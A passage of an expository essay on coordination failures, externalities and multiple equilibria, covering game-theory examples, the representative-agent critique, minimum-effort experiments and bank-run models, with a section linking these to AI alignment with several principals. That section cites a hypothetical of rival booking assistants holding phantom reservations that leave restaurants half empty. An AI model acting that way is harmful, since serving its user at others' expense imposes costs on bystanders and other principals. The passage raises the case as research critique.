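# Coordination failures and multiple equilibria that single-agent models cannot represent, in economics and in AI alignment

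## What does a model with one decision-maker leave out?

A bank lends out most of the money its customers deposit, so it cannot repay them all on the same day. If one person owned every deposit, that person would have no reason to rush to withdraw, because nobody else could get to the money first, and forcing the bank to call in its loans early would only reduce the owner's own savings. When the same deposits are split among a thousand people, each has to consider what the other 999 will do. A depositor who expects the rest to withdraw does best to withdraw before them, even if the bank was sound before the withdrawals began.

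Economists call the run a coordination failure because the depositors are stuck in one stable pattern of behaviour when another, equally open to them, would be better for all of them. They have long used the idea to study depressions. It also underlies a long-standing complaint about economic models that use one imaginary individual to represent a whole population, since that individual has no other depositors whose withdrawals they could fear. Some AI researchers now make a similar complaint about work on getting an AI system to serve one person or organisation. Judging either complaint requires a little game theory.

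### Two games in a rowing boat

A game consists of players, the actions open to each, and payoffs, which are numbers measuring how well each player does under every combination of actions. A player's best response is the action that gives that player the highest payoff, given what the others do. An equilibrium is a set of actions in which each is a best response to the rest, so nobody gains by changing alone. John Nash defined it in 1950. *The Nash equilibrium* (Holt and Roth, 2004) suggests testing for one by having all the players announce their actions at the same moment and seeing whether anyone wants to reconsider, though an outcome can pass this test without being a good one.

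In *Evolution and the Social Contract*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms (2007) uses David Hume's example of two men in a rowing boat to show how much a single payoff can matter. The men sit side by side with one oar each. A man who rows alone just turns the boat in circles, so rowing is worth the effort only if the other man rows too. In each cell below, your payoff as one of the rowers comes first and the other man's second.

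| One oar each | Other rows | Other rests |
|---|---|---|
| You row | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| You rest | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |

In the next case, the two rowers sit one behind the other, each with a full set of oars. Both are very tired, and there is no longer a hot dinner across the lake. They would still rather get home than camp on the shore, but each prefers to rest whatever the other does.

| Two sets of oars, both men tired | Other rows | Other rests |
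|---|---|---|
| You row | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| You rest | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The only difference is that a tired man who rests while the other rows gets 4 instead of 2. Resting is now better than rowing whether the other man rows (4 against 3) or rests (2 against 1). So both rest and get 2, although both would get 3 if they rowed. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game whose only equilibrium is worse for all players than another outcome. Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood ran it as an experiment at the Rand Corporation in January 1950, and Albert Tucker later added the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess. As Holt and Roth point out, people in laboratories often cooperate to some extent, so the equilibrium is an unreliable forecast. But cooperation is fragile because each player gains by abandoning it.

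When each man has one oar, he does best to row if the other rows and rest if the other rests. The game therefore has two equilibria. Both men row and get 3 each, or both rest and get 2 each. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer together or chase hares separately. A coordination failure occurs when players are in an equilibrium that is worse for all of them than another equilibrium of the same game. It is a coordination failure if both men rest, even though neither would gain by rowing alone.

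*The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001) sets the payoffs at 4 for hunting stag together, 3 for hunting hare whatever the other hunter does, and 0 for hunting stag alone. A hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to hunt stag or hare expects 2 from hunting stag, so he hunts hare. Hunting stag has the higher expected payoff only if the chance that the other hunter does the same is above three in four. Two sensible hunters who both want the stag can therefore both hunt hare because they don't trust each other enough.

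An externality, or spillover, is an effect of one party's action on another's payoff that the first party does not take into account. Strategic complementarity means that a party gains more from increasing an action when others do more of it. Cooper and John (1988), in *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models*, distinguish the two formally. The payoff to a player who puts in effort eᵢ while everyone else puts in e is V(eᵢ, e). There is a positive spillover if V rises with e, and complementarity if the gain from a little more effort of one's own rises with e (∂²V/∂eᵢ∂e > 0).

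Both boats have the spillover, because your rowing raises a rowing partner's payoff from 1 to 3. Only the boat with one oar each has the complementarity. There, switching from rest to rowing lowers your payoff by 1 if the other man rests and raises it by 1 if he rows, whereas the tired man loses 1 by rowing whether or not his partner rows.

Cooper and John proved that a game of their kind, with identical players and smoothly varying payoffs, can have several symmetric equilibria only if there is enough complementarity that, at some point, a player responds to a rise in everyone else's effort by raising their own at least one for one. If spillovers are positive throughout, all the players prefer the equilibria with more effort. Even if they coordinate on the best one, an externality remains, and they would all do better by trying harder still, because each player ignores the benefit of their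 effort to the others.

### Why the number of equilibria matters for remedies

In an assurance game, the players need a reason to expect one another to cooperate. A believable announcement or a brief push that moves everyone at once may be enough, and the good outcome then holds without further enforcement because nobody gains by leaving it. Such assurance doesn't help in a prisoner's dilemma, because a tired man who is certain that the other will row still does better by resting, for a payoff of 4. To get cooperation there, somebody has to change the payoffs or the rules and keep them changed.

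American appellate judges each tried to hire law clerks just ahead of the others, until offers were going to students two years before the job began, based on first-year grades. The judges then tried a year-long moratorium, which ended the day after Labor Day 2003. Soon afterwards, Holt and Roth predicted that a moratorium alone would not hold, because it did not change the incentive to move early. Hospitals had once competed for medical students in the same way, and they adopted a central clearinghouse to fix the problem. One difference between clearinghouses that last and those that fail is whether taking part is an equilibrium for applicants and employers.

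The same encounter can, however, be a dilemma or an assurance game, depending on how much of its future one counts. Suppose the tired rowers meet repeatedly, with a 0.6 chance of another trip after each one. Each man chooses between always resting and a conditional policy of rowing until the other rests, then never rowing again. Two conditional rowers each expect a total of 7.5, and two constant resters each expect 5. If a conditional rower meets a constant rester, the rester expects 7 and the rower 4. Since 7.5 exceeds 7 and 5 exceeds 4, each policy is a best response to itself, and the repeated dilemma is an assurance game. Skyrms cautions that although repetition makes cooperation possible, the players still have to trust each other enough to begin.

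### The representative agent

By the early 1990s, macroeconomists commonly modelled all the consumers in an economy as one representative agent, an imaginary individual whose choices stand for the combined choices of the population. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, traced this practice to two wishes. Economists wanted to build their models up from individual choice, and they believed they already had an adequate model of the individual as someone who maximises an objective within a budget. They also wanted the economy to have a unique and stable equilibrium, so that they could change a tax in the model, work out the new equilibrium and attribute the difference to the tax. If there were several equilibria, the economy might respond to the tax by jumping from one to another, making the comparison meaningless.

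Total demand can be badly behaved even when each consumer's demand is well behaved. Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed in the 1970s that the textbook assumptions about consumers imply almost nothing about their total demand except that it is continuous, respects the overall budget, and depends only on relative prices. Almost any pattern of demand with these properties can arise from ordinary consumers, including patterns with many equilibria, some of them unstable. Modeling a single consumer rules out this difficulty by assumption.

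Kirman thought the representative agent deserved "a decent burial" for several reasons. One is that nobody has a general argument that a group of maximisers behaves like a single maximiser. The conditions that would guarantee it are implausible, such as everyone having identical tastes and dividing spending among goods in the same proportions at every income.

Even if a group happens to behave like one consumer, a change of policy can stop it from doing so, because policies usually affect some people more than others, often on purpose. Kirman's example is a margin requirement, which makes investors put up more of their own money when they buy shares on credit. The rule changes the behaviour of only some investors. A model with one representative investor, built to match the market before the rule, no longer matches it afterwards and wrongly predicts the rule's effect on share prices.

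A single consumer who stands in for a group can misrepresent its members' welfare. In 1984, Michael Jerison constructed an example with two consumers, each receiving a fixed share of total income, and two situations with different prices and incomes. Both consumers prefer what they buy in the second situation. Their combined purchases are exactly what a single consumer with ordinary tastes would buy in each situation, but that single consumer prefers the first. The representative's tastes have to match only the total purchases, which don't show who gets what, so they need not reflect how well any actual person is doing. An economist who used those tastes to choose a policy could recommend the situation that everybody likes less.

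Models with one decision-maker are also hard to test. Any test combines two hypotheses, the theory of behaviour and the assumption that one individual can represent everybody, so when a model fails, economists can't tell which was wrong. For example, consumption in the United States moves more smoothly than a standard theory of saving predicts for a single consumer, a puzzle that has produced a large technical literature. According to Kirman, Richard Clarida obtained smooth total consumption from consumers who each followed the theory, by letting people of different ages live at the same time.

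These objections do not depend on coordination. But Kirman also wanted economists to treat unemployment as a coordination failure, which a model with one agent cannot represent because that agent has nobody to coordinate with. Glasner (2015), in *Representative Agents, Homunculi and Faith-Based Macroeconomics*, compares representative-agent models to a traffic model that solves for the best plan of a representative vehicle. Such a model cannot represent congestion, which arises from interactions between vehicles. Glasner concedes that a representative-agent model can have an equilibrium that is not the best possible one, but he objects that it cannot explain how interaction produces that result.

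A model with one decision-maker leaves out interactions like the one Howitt (2001) describes in *Coordination Failures*. Firms expect customers to be hard to find, so they put less effort into hiring. Vacancies fall and unemployed people take longer to find work. Their incomes drop and they buy less, which makes customers hard to find. If firms had expected plenty of customers, the same process would have made that expectation come true. Both outcomes are self-fulfilling equilibria, which exist because the players expect them. In the bad equilibrium, offering to work for less does not help unemployed workers, because their problem is finding any employer with an opening.

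In 1932 the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen drew a diagram of two firms with a low-employment and a high-employment equilibrium, which Assous and Carret (2022) reconstruct in *Jan Tinbergen and Johan G. Koopmans on Multiple Equilibria and Coordination Failures*. A firm that hires alone loses profit because its output rises by more than the demand for it. Both firms can gain if they expand together in the right proportion, and Tinbergen concluded that organised action could achieve this where competition could not. He never wrote down the equations, and within months J. G. Koopmans objected that the market theory Tinbergen had relied on could not yield the equilibria in his diagram. In that theory, all labour offered is employed at any equilibrium, and no equilibrium counts as better than another.

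Several equilibria do not by themselves amount to a coordination failure, a point from Koopmans that also limits what one can conclude from the Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu result. In the basic competitive model every equilibrium is efficient, so none can be worse for everyone than another. A good and a bad equilibrium can arise only if people affect each other through something besides prices, such as the difficulty of finding customers in Howitt's account.

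Howitt himself has doubts about coordination-failure models. They assume that people anticipate each other's behaviour almost perfectly yet cannot agree on the better outcome, which is apparently the simpler task. They are also little help in predicting a policy's effects without an account of equilibrium selection, meaning what determines which of several equilibria a group ends up in. Economists had adopted the representative agent partly to avoid this problem, and its convenience largely explains why it survived its critics. Kirman compared its users to a man who drops his keys in the dark and searches under the street light because he can see better there.

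### The parallel question about AI

A principal is a person or organisation on whose behalf an AI system acts. The term comes from economics, where a principal delegates a task to an agent who may have other aims or better information, as shareholders do with a manager. An AI system can have several principals at once: the company that trained it, the business that deploys it and the customer who uses it. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, also includes regulators and people whom the system merely affects, and treats conflict among all these parties as a source of misalignment in its own right. A system could have a well-specified objective and conceal nothing, and still serve one group at another's expense. Strictly, bystanders are not principals, because the system does not act on their behalf, and harm to them is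 an externality. But principals can also harm each other, and the principals of one system compete and share resources with the principals of others.

Much alignment research sets these coordination problems aside. Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, calls an AI aligned with an operator H when it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". The definition covers only one operator, the principal who runs and directs the system. Christiano kept it narrow on purpose, to separate an urgent problem from others that he expected to need different techniques. Single-principal alignment is research on making an AI system do what one principal wants, with everyone else treated as part of the environment. Studying one AI system at a time is a different simplification, since a team of agents can serve a single principal. Anthropic (2026) reports that the vast majority of AI safety research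 so far has looked at the behaviour of a single agent. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, argue that a system can follow its specification perfectly and still take part in collective harm, or help tip a society into the worse of several equilibria. They imagine rival booking assistants that do their jobs by holding phantom reservations for their users, until fully booked restaurants stand half empty. It remains to be asked whether research on one AI and one operator leaves out what the representative agent leaves out and, where it does, whether the missing part is a dilemma with one bad equilibrium or a situation with both a bad equilibrium and a good one.

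## Why can a lone optimiser not be caught in a coordination failure?

A lone optimiser is a single decision-maker who controls every choice in the model and maximises one objective, like a person who owned every deposit in the bank. Unlike a crowd of depositors, it takes into account how each choice affects everybody, which removes externalities, and it can change all the choices at once, which rules out coordination failures. Cooper and John's 1988 model can be used to separate these two effects, because the same payoffs can be given either to many players or to one optimiser.

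### Where the players stop and where a lone optimiser stops

Each player in the model chooses an effort between zero and some maximum. As before, V(eᵢ, e) is the payoff from choosing eᵢ when everyone else chooses e. Effort can mean hours worked, goods produced or time spent looking for customers.

Two rates of change matter. V₁ is the rate at which a player's payoff rises with the player's own effort, after subtracting the cost of that effort. V₂ is the rate at which it rises with everybody else's effort, which is the spillover. A player controls only eᵢ, and so keeps adjusting it until V₁ is zero. In a symmetric equilibrium everyone chooses the same effort, so the players stop where

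V₁(e, e) = 0.

Now let a lone optimiser choose one effort level for everybody. Its objective is V(e, e), and when it raises e, it raises a player's own effort and everybody else's together. It therefore stops where

V₁(e, e) + V₂(e, e) = 0.

Suppose the members of a team share what they produce. A worker deciding whether to stay another hour weighs their share of the extra output against being tired. Someone who sets the hours for the whole team also counts what each worker gains when all the others stay.

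Suppose the players are in an equilibrium with a positive spillover. V₁ is zero there, so nobody gains by working slightly harder alone. But if they all worked slightly harder, each player's payoff would rise at the rate V₂. Every equilibrium with a spillover is therefore inefficient, and if the spillover is positive, a lone optimiser could stop at a higher effort that satisfies its own condition. This argument requires neither multiple equilibria nor complementarity.

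The lone optimiser's condition concerns only small changes, so if the objective has several peaks, the condition holds at each of them, including the low ones. Cooper and John define their "cooperative equilibria" in this local way, so these are not necessarily the best outcomes. A lone optimiser that maximises its objective over the whole range has to compare the peaks and choose the highest.

### What it takes to have several equilibria

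A player's best response changes at the rate −V₁₂/V₁₁ as everybody else's effort rises. V₁₂ measures complementarity, and V₁₁ is negative because each extra unit of the player's own effort is worth less than the one before. Best responses are steep when complementarity is strong and returns to the player's own effort diminish slowly.

Suppose that effort levels of 2 and 5 are both symmetric equilibria. The best response to 2 is 2 and the best response to 5 is 5, so the best response rises by 3 when the others' effort rises by 3. Its average slope between the two equilibria is 1, so if the curve is smooth, it must have a slope of 1 somewhere between them. Several symmetric equilibria therefore require a one-for-one response at some point. Without complementarity the slope is never positive, so there can be only one symmetric equilibrium.

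A slope of 1 somewhere still does not guarantee more than one equilibrium, because the curve can be steep for a stretch without returning to the line where a player's effort equals everyone else's. But a slope above 1 at an equilibrium does guarantee other equilibria. When everyone else's effort is just above that equilibrium, a player wants to do more than they do. The model assumes that when everyone else is near maximum effort, a player wants to do less than they do, so the curve must cross the line again in between.

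Evidence of complementarity is therefore not evidence of several equilibria. *Strategic complementarity in games* (Vives and Vravosinos, 2024) reports a finding by Amiti and colleagues that large Belgian manufacturers respond strongly to other firms' prices, while small ones do not respond. Whether such responses could support more than one price level also depends on whether firms ever match changes in other firms' prices one for one.

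The requirement is weaker when the choice is yes or no. Ball and Romer (1987), in *Sticky Prices as Coordination Failure*, model producers who can pay a small fixed cost to change their prices after a change in the money supply. Suppose each is willing to pay if its ideal price has moved by more than 2 per cent, and that ideal price rises by half a per cent for every 1 per cent rise in other prices. If the money supply grows by 3 per cent and the others leave their prices alone, a producer's ideal price rises by only 1.5 per cent, so changing its actual price is not worth the cost. If the others adjust, its ideal price rises by the full 3 per cent, and it adjusts too. Both outcomes are equilibria for any increase in the money supply between 2 and 4 per cent, even though each producer's ideal price responds to a rise in other prices by only half as much.

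### Which equilibrium is better

When there are several equilibria, the sign of the spillover, V₂, determines which is best. Suppose everyone else's effort rises gradually from a low equilibrium to a higher one, and the remaining player chooses a best response at each step. Small changes in this player's own effort don't affect the payoff, because V₁ is zero at a best response, so the payoff changes only through V₂. If V₂ is positive all the way up, the player does better at the higher equilibrium, and since the players are identical, so does everyone. If each player's effort harms the others, V₂ is negative and everyone prefers the equilibrium with the least effort.

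This ranking holds even if payoffs are not smooth or players differ. Vives and Vravosinos describe a general theory in which actions can come in indivisible units and each player can choose several things at once. If the players' actions are complements, there is always a largest and a smallest equilibrium. With positive spillovers, the largest is the best equilibrium for everyone and the smallest is the worst.

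Without complementarity there can still be several asymmetric equilibria. For example, when two drivers meet at a narrow bridge, each does best to go if the other waits and to wait if the other goes. There are two equilibria, which differ in who goes first. Each driver prefers to go first, so neither equilibrium is worse for both, and neither is a coordination failure.

Complementarity also produces multipliers, which make the players' combined response to a shock larger than one player's response would be if the others did not respond. In Cooper and John's example, producers in each of two sectors spend half their income on the other sector's goods. If outsiders spend enough to raise output in each sector by one unit, the producers' own spending then adds a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on, so each sector's output rises by two units in all. This economy has only one equilibrium with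 trade, so a large response to a small shock does not show that an economy has jumped from one equilibrium to another. If each sector's producers consumed only their own output, each sector would in effect be a lone optimiser, and the spillovers and any coordination failure would disappear.

### A game with three equilibria

Suppose many traders are looking for partners to trade with. Each chooses an effort between 0 and 1, and e is the average effort. The payoff is

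V(eᵢ, e) = eᵢ·g(e) − eᵢ²/2, where g(e) = 3e² − 2e³.

The return on each unit of effort, g(e), rises along an S-shaped curve from 0, when nobody else is looking, to 1, when everybody else is looking as hard as possible. The cost of effort is eᵢ²/2. Vives (2007), in *Games of Strategic Complementarities*, uses payoffs of this form to describe both searching for trading partners and adopting a new technology.

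V₁ is g(e) − eᵢ, so a trader's best response is effort g(e). An equilibrium requires g(e) = e, which holds at 0, 1/2 and 1, with payoffs of 0, 1/8 and 1/2 respectively. If the traders could choose only 0 or 1, this would be an assurance game. Two traders who both search would get 1/2 each, one who searches alone would lose 1/2, and anyone who does not search would get 0.

The equilibrium at 1/2 is unstable because the best response has a slope of 1.5 there, which magnifies any small departure. If the traders start at 0.4 and each keeps choosing a best response to the latest average, average effort falls to 0.35, 0.28, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.03, and approaches zero. If they start at 0.6, it rises to 0.65, 0.72, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.97, and approaches 1.

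Each step down from 0.4 is sensible for the trader who takes it. When everybody is at 0.4, each gets about 0.061, but a trader who cuts back to 0.352 while the others stay at 0.4 gets about 0.062. They all have the same reason to cut back, and when they all do, each gets about 0.038.

A lone optimiser who sets everyone's effort maximises

V(e, e) = e·g(e) − e²/2 = 3e³ − 2e⁴ − e²/2.

The lone optimiser loses nothing by giving everyone the same effort, because for any given average the total cost is lowest when efforts are equal. The slope of this objective is e(8e − 1)(1 − e), which is negative between 0 and 1/8 and positive between 1/8 and 1. The objective therefore peaks at e = 0, where its value is 0, and at e = 1, where its value is 1/2. The optimiser compares the two peaks and picks e = 1.

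When everyone's effort is 0.4, a little more effort lowers a trader's own payoff, since V₁ is −0.048. The spillover V₂ is 0.576. Each trader considers only V₁ and so reduces effort. A lone optimiser adds the two rates, gets 0.528, and raises everyone's effort.

### A search failure and an equilibrium trap

Some procedures for maximising an objective can miss its highest peak. A hill-climber takes small steps in whichever direction improves the objective and stops when neither direction does. Even if it controls everyone's effort, it gets stuck at 0 if it starts below 1/8, because the objective falls before it rises as effort increases. Someone looking only at where it ended up could mistake this for a coordination failure.

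| Starting effort | Traders who each choose a best response | Hill-climber who sets everyone's effort | Lone optimiser who compares every level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Between 1/8 and 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Above 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The hill-climber's problem is a search failure. It could have chosen 1 at any time, but it never tried 1 because its steps were too small. Larger steps, a few random starting points, or a check of every level of effort would solve the problem.

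The traders have a different problem. When nobody else is searching, a trader who chooses effort eᵢ gets −eᵢ²/2. This has only one peak, at 0, so a trader who makes no effort has already found the best available action. Improving how each trader optimises their own effort would not help, because the better outcome requires many traders to change their efforts, and each controls only their own.

A lone optimiser cannot be caught in a coordination failure because a coordination failure requires each decision-maker to take somebody else's choice as given. When one decision-maker controls all the choices, the better equilibrium is one of its options. If it doesn't choose that option, the cause is its search or its objective. In some games, a single maximiser with a specially built objective can reproduce what the players do, but that objective need not measure anybody's welfare.

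The spillover V₂ is zero at the bad equilibrium, 0, because a trader who makes no effort gains nothing when the others start to look for partners. An economist who measured only small changes there would find no externality. The loss appears only when one compares 0 with the equilibrium at 1, where V₂ is also zero and the players do as well as the lone optimiser.

### An externality with one equilibrium

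Compare this with the payoff

V(eᵢ, e) = eᵢ + e − eᵢ²/2,

where effort can be anything from 0 to 3. A player gains one unit from each unit of personal effort and one from each unit of the others' average effort. V₁ is 1 − eᵢ, so everybody chooses 1 whatever the others do, and each gets 1.5. For a lone optimiser, V₁ + V₂ is 2 − e, so it sets everyone's effort at 2, and each gets 2.

There is no complementarity here. The others' effort raises a player's payoff but doesn't change how much that player gains from working, so the best response is always 1. Since there is only one equilibrium, the players haven't failed to reach a better one. They wouldn't stay at 2 if somebody put them there, because a player who dropped back to 1 would get 2.5 instead of 2. If the only choices are 1 and 2, two players face a prisoner's dilemma. They get 2 each if both choose 2 and 1.5 each if both choose 1. If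 only one chooses 2, that player gets 1 and the other gets 2.5.

Foley (2015), in *Social Interaction Models and Keynes' Macroeconomics*, has a general version with separate terms for complementarity and for pure externalities. Leaving out a further externality term that he also allows, a player with effort x, when the others choose z, gets

−x²/2 + αx + βxz + γz.

The constant α is the private reward for effort, β measures complementarity, and γ is a benefit from the others' effort that does not affect anyone's incentive to work. Setting α and γ to 1 and β to 0 gives the example just described. In general, the players' condition gives x = α/(1 − β) and a planner's gives x = (α + γ)/(1 − 2β), provided both values are within the permitted range and β is below 1/2.

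Complementarity can create an inefficiency without creating a second equilibrium. With α = 1, β = 1/4 and γ = 0, the players choose 4/3 and a planner chooses 2, because each player ignores how much their own effort adds to the others' returns. Three equilibria become possible once β exceeds 1 and the range of efforts has limits. In one of Foley's examples, with α = 1, β = 2, γ = 0 and effort limited to between −1.5 and 1.5, the equilibria are −1.5, −1 and 1.5. The middle one is unstable, and the planner chooses 1.5. In his formula, the amount of complementarity determines whether there can be several equilibria, while γ affects only the planner's choice.

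### Bryant's bottleneck

A model can have infinitely many equilibria when the least effort in a group limits what everyone gets. John Bryant introduced such a model of production in *A Simple Rational Expectations Keynes-type Model* (1983). As Cooper and John present it, each player's consumption equals the smaller of that player's effort and everybody else's, and effort lowers the player's utility.

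If the others all choose 3, a player who chooses 4 puts in an extra unit of effort and gets nothing for it. A player who chooses 2 saves effort but loses consumption. As long as the consumption is worth more than the effort it takes, the best response is to match the others exactly. Let ê be the effort level at which one more unit of consumption is worth exactly the effort it takes. Then every common effort from zero up to ê is an equilibrium, and every player prefers the higher ones. A lone optimiser would choose ê. The slope of a player's payoff changes abruptly where their effort matches the others', so the reasoning about smooth curves does not apply directly. Up to ê, the best response runs along the line where a player's effort equals everyone else's, instead of crossing it at separate points.

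*An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results on Coordination* (Crawford, 1991) describes experiments in which Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil had students play a game of this kind. In groups of 14 to 16, each student chose an effort from 1 to 7 without communicating. A player earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times the player's own effort. Each player earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1. A player who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned 10 cents.

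A lone optimiser that set everyone's effort could reach 7 from any starting point, even by crude hill-climbing, because each player would earn another 10 cents each time it raised all the efforts by one. The students' first choices varied widely, but their efforts then fell quickly, and within ten rounds 72 per cent had reached the lowest effort. When the experimenters made effort free, 84 per cent chose 7 at once and 96 per cent had reached it by the fifth round. After they restored the cost, 84 per cent fell to the lowest effort within five rounds.

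Crawford attributes the result to uncertainty about what the others would do. This uncertainty matters more in a larger group. Suppose each of the others will choose either 7 or 1. Choosing 7 then has the higher expected payoff only if the chance that they all choose 7 is better than even. A player with one partner needs to think the partner more likely than not to choose 7. A player in a group of 16, who treats the other 15 choices as independent, needs to be more than 95 per cent sure that each person will choose 7. This matches Crawford's remark that most people seem to think the highest effort is a good bet in small groups but not in large ones.

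### What remains when everyone wants the same thing

Sharing the payoffs separates the two advantages of a lone optimiser. Suppose each player receives the group's average payoff but still chooses only their own effort. All players then want the same thing, and each takes full account of how their effort affects the others.

This is enough in the game with a pure externality, because a player's extra effort is now worth as much to that player as to the group. Everybody therefore chooses 2, whatever they expect from the others. The lone optimiser did better than the original players only because it counted the spillover, so the example shows an externality but not multiple equilibria.

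The bad equilibrium remains in the students' game. If 16 players are at effort 1 and one of them moves to 7, the lowest effort is still 1. The extra effort costs 60 cents and gains nothing, so everyone's share falls by 3.75 cents. Even a player who cared only about the group would stay at 1. The trap remains even though players now take every effect of their choices into account, so this game shows the problem of multiple equilibria.

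The search for trading partners involves both. Under shared payoffs, traders who begin at 0.4 move up to 1, because they now count the benefit to the others. But if they begin below 1/8, they still fall to 0. Accounting for the externality shrinks the range of starting points that lead to the bad equilibrium from below 1/2 to below 1/8, but does not remove the equilibrium. The crude hill-climber gets stuck in the same range below 1/8. It can escape by trying a distant level of effort for everybody, whereas a trader who tries one alone makes the extra effort for no benefit.

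The same distinction matters in reinforcement learning, which trains AI agents by rewarding what they do. Researchers often describe several agents with a shared reward as a single decision-maker choosing a combined action. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, accepts this description for a central planner but rejects it for agents that learn independently. The description gives the correct value for the best combined action, but if several combinations are equally good, it leaves out which one each agent will aim for. He also points out that noisy independent learning can settle on the safer equilibrium instead of the one with the highest payoffs, as when both of Skyrms's hunters choose hare.

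Another common shortcut is to treat the other agents as part of the environment. According to Garrido-Merchán, this is correct while their behaviour is fixed, but not while they are all learning at once. A developer who chooses the combined actions of a whole team of agents can act as a lone optimiser, but agents that learn and choose separately are players in a game, even when they all have exactly the same reward.

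## How does a bank run fulfil itself, and do real runs happen that way?

*Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig 2000, a reprint of their 1983 article) showed that the contract that makes a bank useful to depositors has a second equilibrium in which they all run. This equilibrium arises from an ordinary deposit contract, whereas the bad equilibrium in the search for trading partners exists only because the payoffs were chosen to produce it. Newspapers and regulators have also recorded what happened in thousands of actual bank runs and failures.

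### A bank with 100 depositors

Diamond (2007), in *Banks and Liquidity Creation*, works through the model with small numbers. Each of 100 people has 1 to invest. The only investment available is worth 1 if cashed in early and 2 if held until a later date. A quarter of the people will need their money early, but nobody knows in advance who. Others can't verify the need when it comes, so people can't buy ordinary insurance against it.

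People who invest 1 alone get 1 back if they need the money early and 2 otherwise. A bank can narrow this gap by putting 100 deposits of 1 into the same investment and promising 1.28 to anyone who withdraws early. If only the 25 people who need money early withdraw, the bank pays out 32. The other 68 doubles to 136, so the 75 who waited get about 1.81 each. The average payment is 1.68, compared with 1.75 for people who invest alone, but people who dislike risk enough still prefer the bank. Diamond measures how well off someone is by 1 − 1/c, where c is the money they receive, so each extra unit is worth less than the one before. On this measure, the expected score is 0.391 with the bank and 0.375 without it.

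An early payment of 1.28 is the best the bank can do on that measure. Each unit it pays early leaves it two fewer units to pay later, so it should raise the early payment until a little more money is worth exactly twice as much to a needy depositor as to a patient one. A small extra amount is worth 1/c² per unit to a depositor who receives c, so the later payment should be √2 times the early one. Given what the bank has to share out, the payments are 1.28 and 1.81.

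### The tipping point

Because the bank can't tell who is needy, patient depositors can also ask for 1.28. If a fraction f of all depositors withdraw early, the bank has to cash in 1.28f of its investment. The rest doubles, and each person who waited gets

2(1 − 1.28f)/(1 − f).

| Early withdrawals out of 100 | Payment to each person who waits |
|---|---|
| 25 | 1.81 |
| 40 | 1.63 |
| 50 | 1.44 |
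| 56 | 1.29 |
| 57 | 1.26 |
| 70 | 0.69 |
| 79 or more | 0 |

Waiting is better as long as this payment is above 1.28. The two are equal when 2 − 2.56f = 1.28 − 1.28f, which gives f = 0.5625. A patient depositor should therefore wait if they expect fewer than 56.25 per cent of depositors to withdraw, and withdraw if they expect more. The bank runs out of money when f reaches 1/1.28, about 78 per cent.

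If everyone expects only the 25 needy people to withdraw, a patient depositor can take 1.28 now or 1.81 later, and so waits. The expectation is correct, so this is an equilibrium. If everyone expects everyone else to withdraw, a patient depositor who waits will get nothing, and so withdraws too. That expectation is also correct, so this is a second equilibrium. The bank pays about 78 people and the rest get nothing. Depositors get 1 each on average, with a risk of getting nothing, so they would all have done better to invest alone.

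A patient depositor who withdraws harms the others, because the bank gives up money that would have doubled. But when the others are waiting, that depositor also loses about 0.53 by withdrawing, and so has no incentive to leave the good equilibrium. The depositors are therefore playing an assurance game.

Small doubts don't start a run in this model. A patient depositor who expects 27 withdrawals instead of 25 still waits, and during a run, nobody leaves the queue on hearing that three people have stayed at home. To start or stop a run, the number of withdrawals depositors expect has to cross 56 all at once. Diamond thinks this takes something that nearly all depositors see and believe the others have seen. A newspaper story that the bank is in trouble could start a run even if many readers know it's false, because they can't be sure that others know. Even sunspots could start a run if everybody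 believed that they did. He adds that a bank would be wise to have a large lobby, so that an ordinary queue doesn't reach the street and alarm passers-by.

The model shows that a run is possible but gives no way to work out how likely it is. This gap made Howitt doubt coordination-failure models in general. It also affects the bank's choice, since promising 1.28 is best only if the good equilibrium always occurs.

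### Depositors with slightly different information

Diamond's depositors all know exactly how good the bank's investment is. In a global game, each player has a private estimate of the payoffs that may be slightly wrong. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme in 1993, and Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin in 1998, showed that small errors in these estimates can leave only one equilibrium in a game that would otherwise have several. Goldstein and Pauzner (2005), in *Demand-Deposit Contracts and the Probability of Bank Runs*, extended the method to a bank like Diamond and Dybvig's.

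Suppose the bank's investment pays 2 at the later date with probability p and otherwise nothing. For simplicity, suppose also that depositors care only about the average payment and that the bank promises 1.10 for early withdrawals. If only the 25 needy people withdraw, the bank pays out 27.5 and keeps 72.5, which becomes 145 if the investment succeeds. Each of the 75 patient depositors then expects 1.93p. When p is below 0.57, this is less than 1.10, and a patient depositor withdraws even if all the other patient depositors wait. If p is above 0.57 and everybody knows it exactly, running and waiting are both equilibria.

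Now suppose each depositor has a slightly inaccurate estimate of p. People with estimates clearly below 0.57 will withdraw regardless of what they expect others to do. Someone whose estimate is just above 0.57 knows that many others probably have lower estimates and will withdraw, so they withdraw too. People with slightly higher estimates must then allow for those withdrawals, and the same reasoning extends to higher estimates still. Similar reasoning works down from the highest estimates. Goldstein and Pauzner assume that conditions can very occasionally be so good that no patient depositor would withdraw, whatever the others did. People with estimates just short of those conditions expect most others to wait, so they also wait. The two chains of reasoning meet at a single threshold, below which patient depositors withdraw and above which they wait.

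A depositor whose estimate is exactly at the threshold can't tell whether it is high or low compared with everyone else's, so every number of withdrawals from 25 to 100 seems equally likely. On average, withdrawing pays about 1.09 and waiting about 1.37p. These are equal when p is 0.80, so patient depositors run if p is below 0.80 and wait if it is above.

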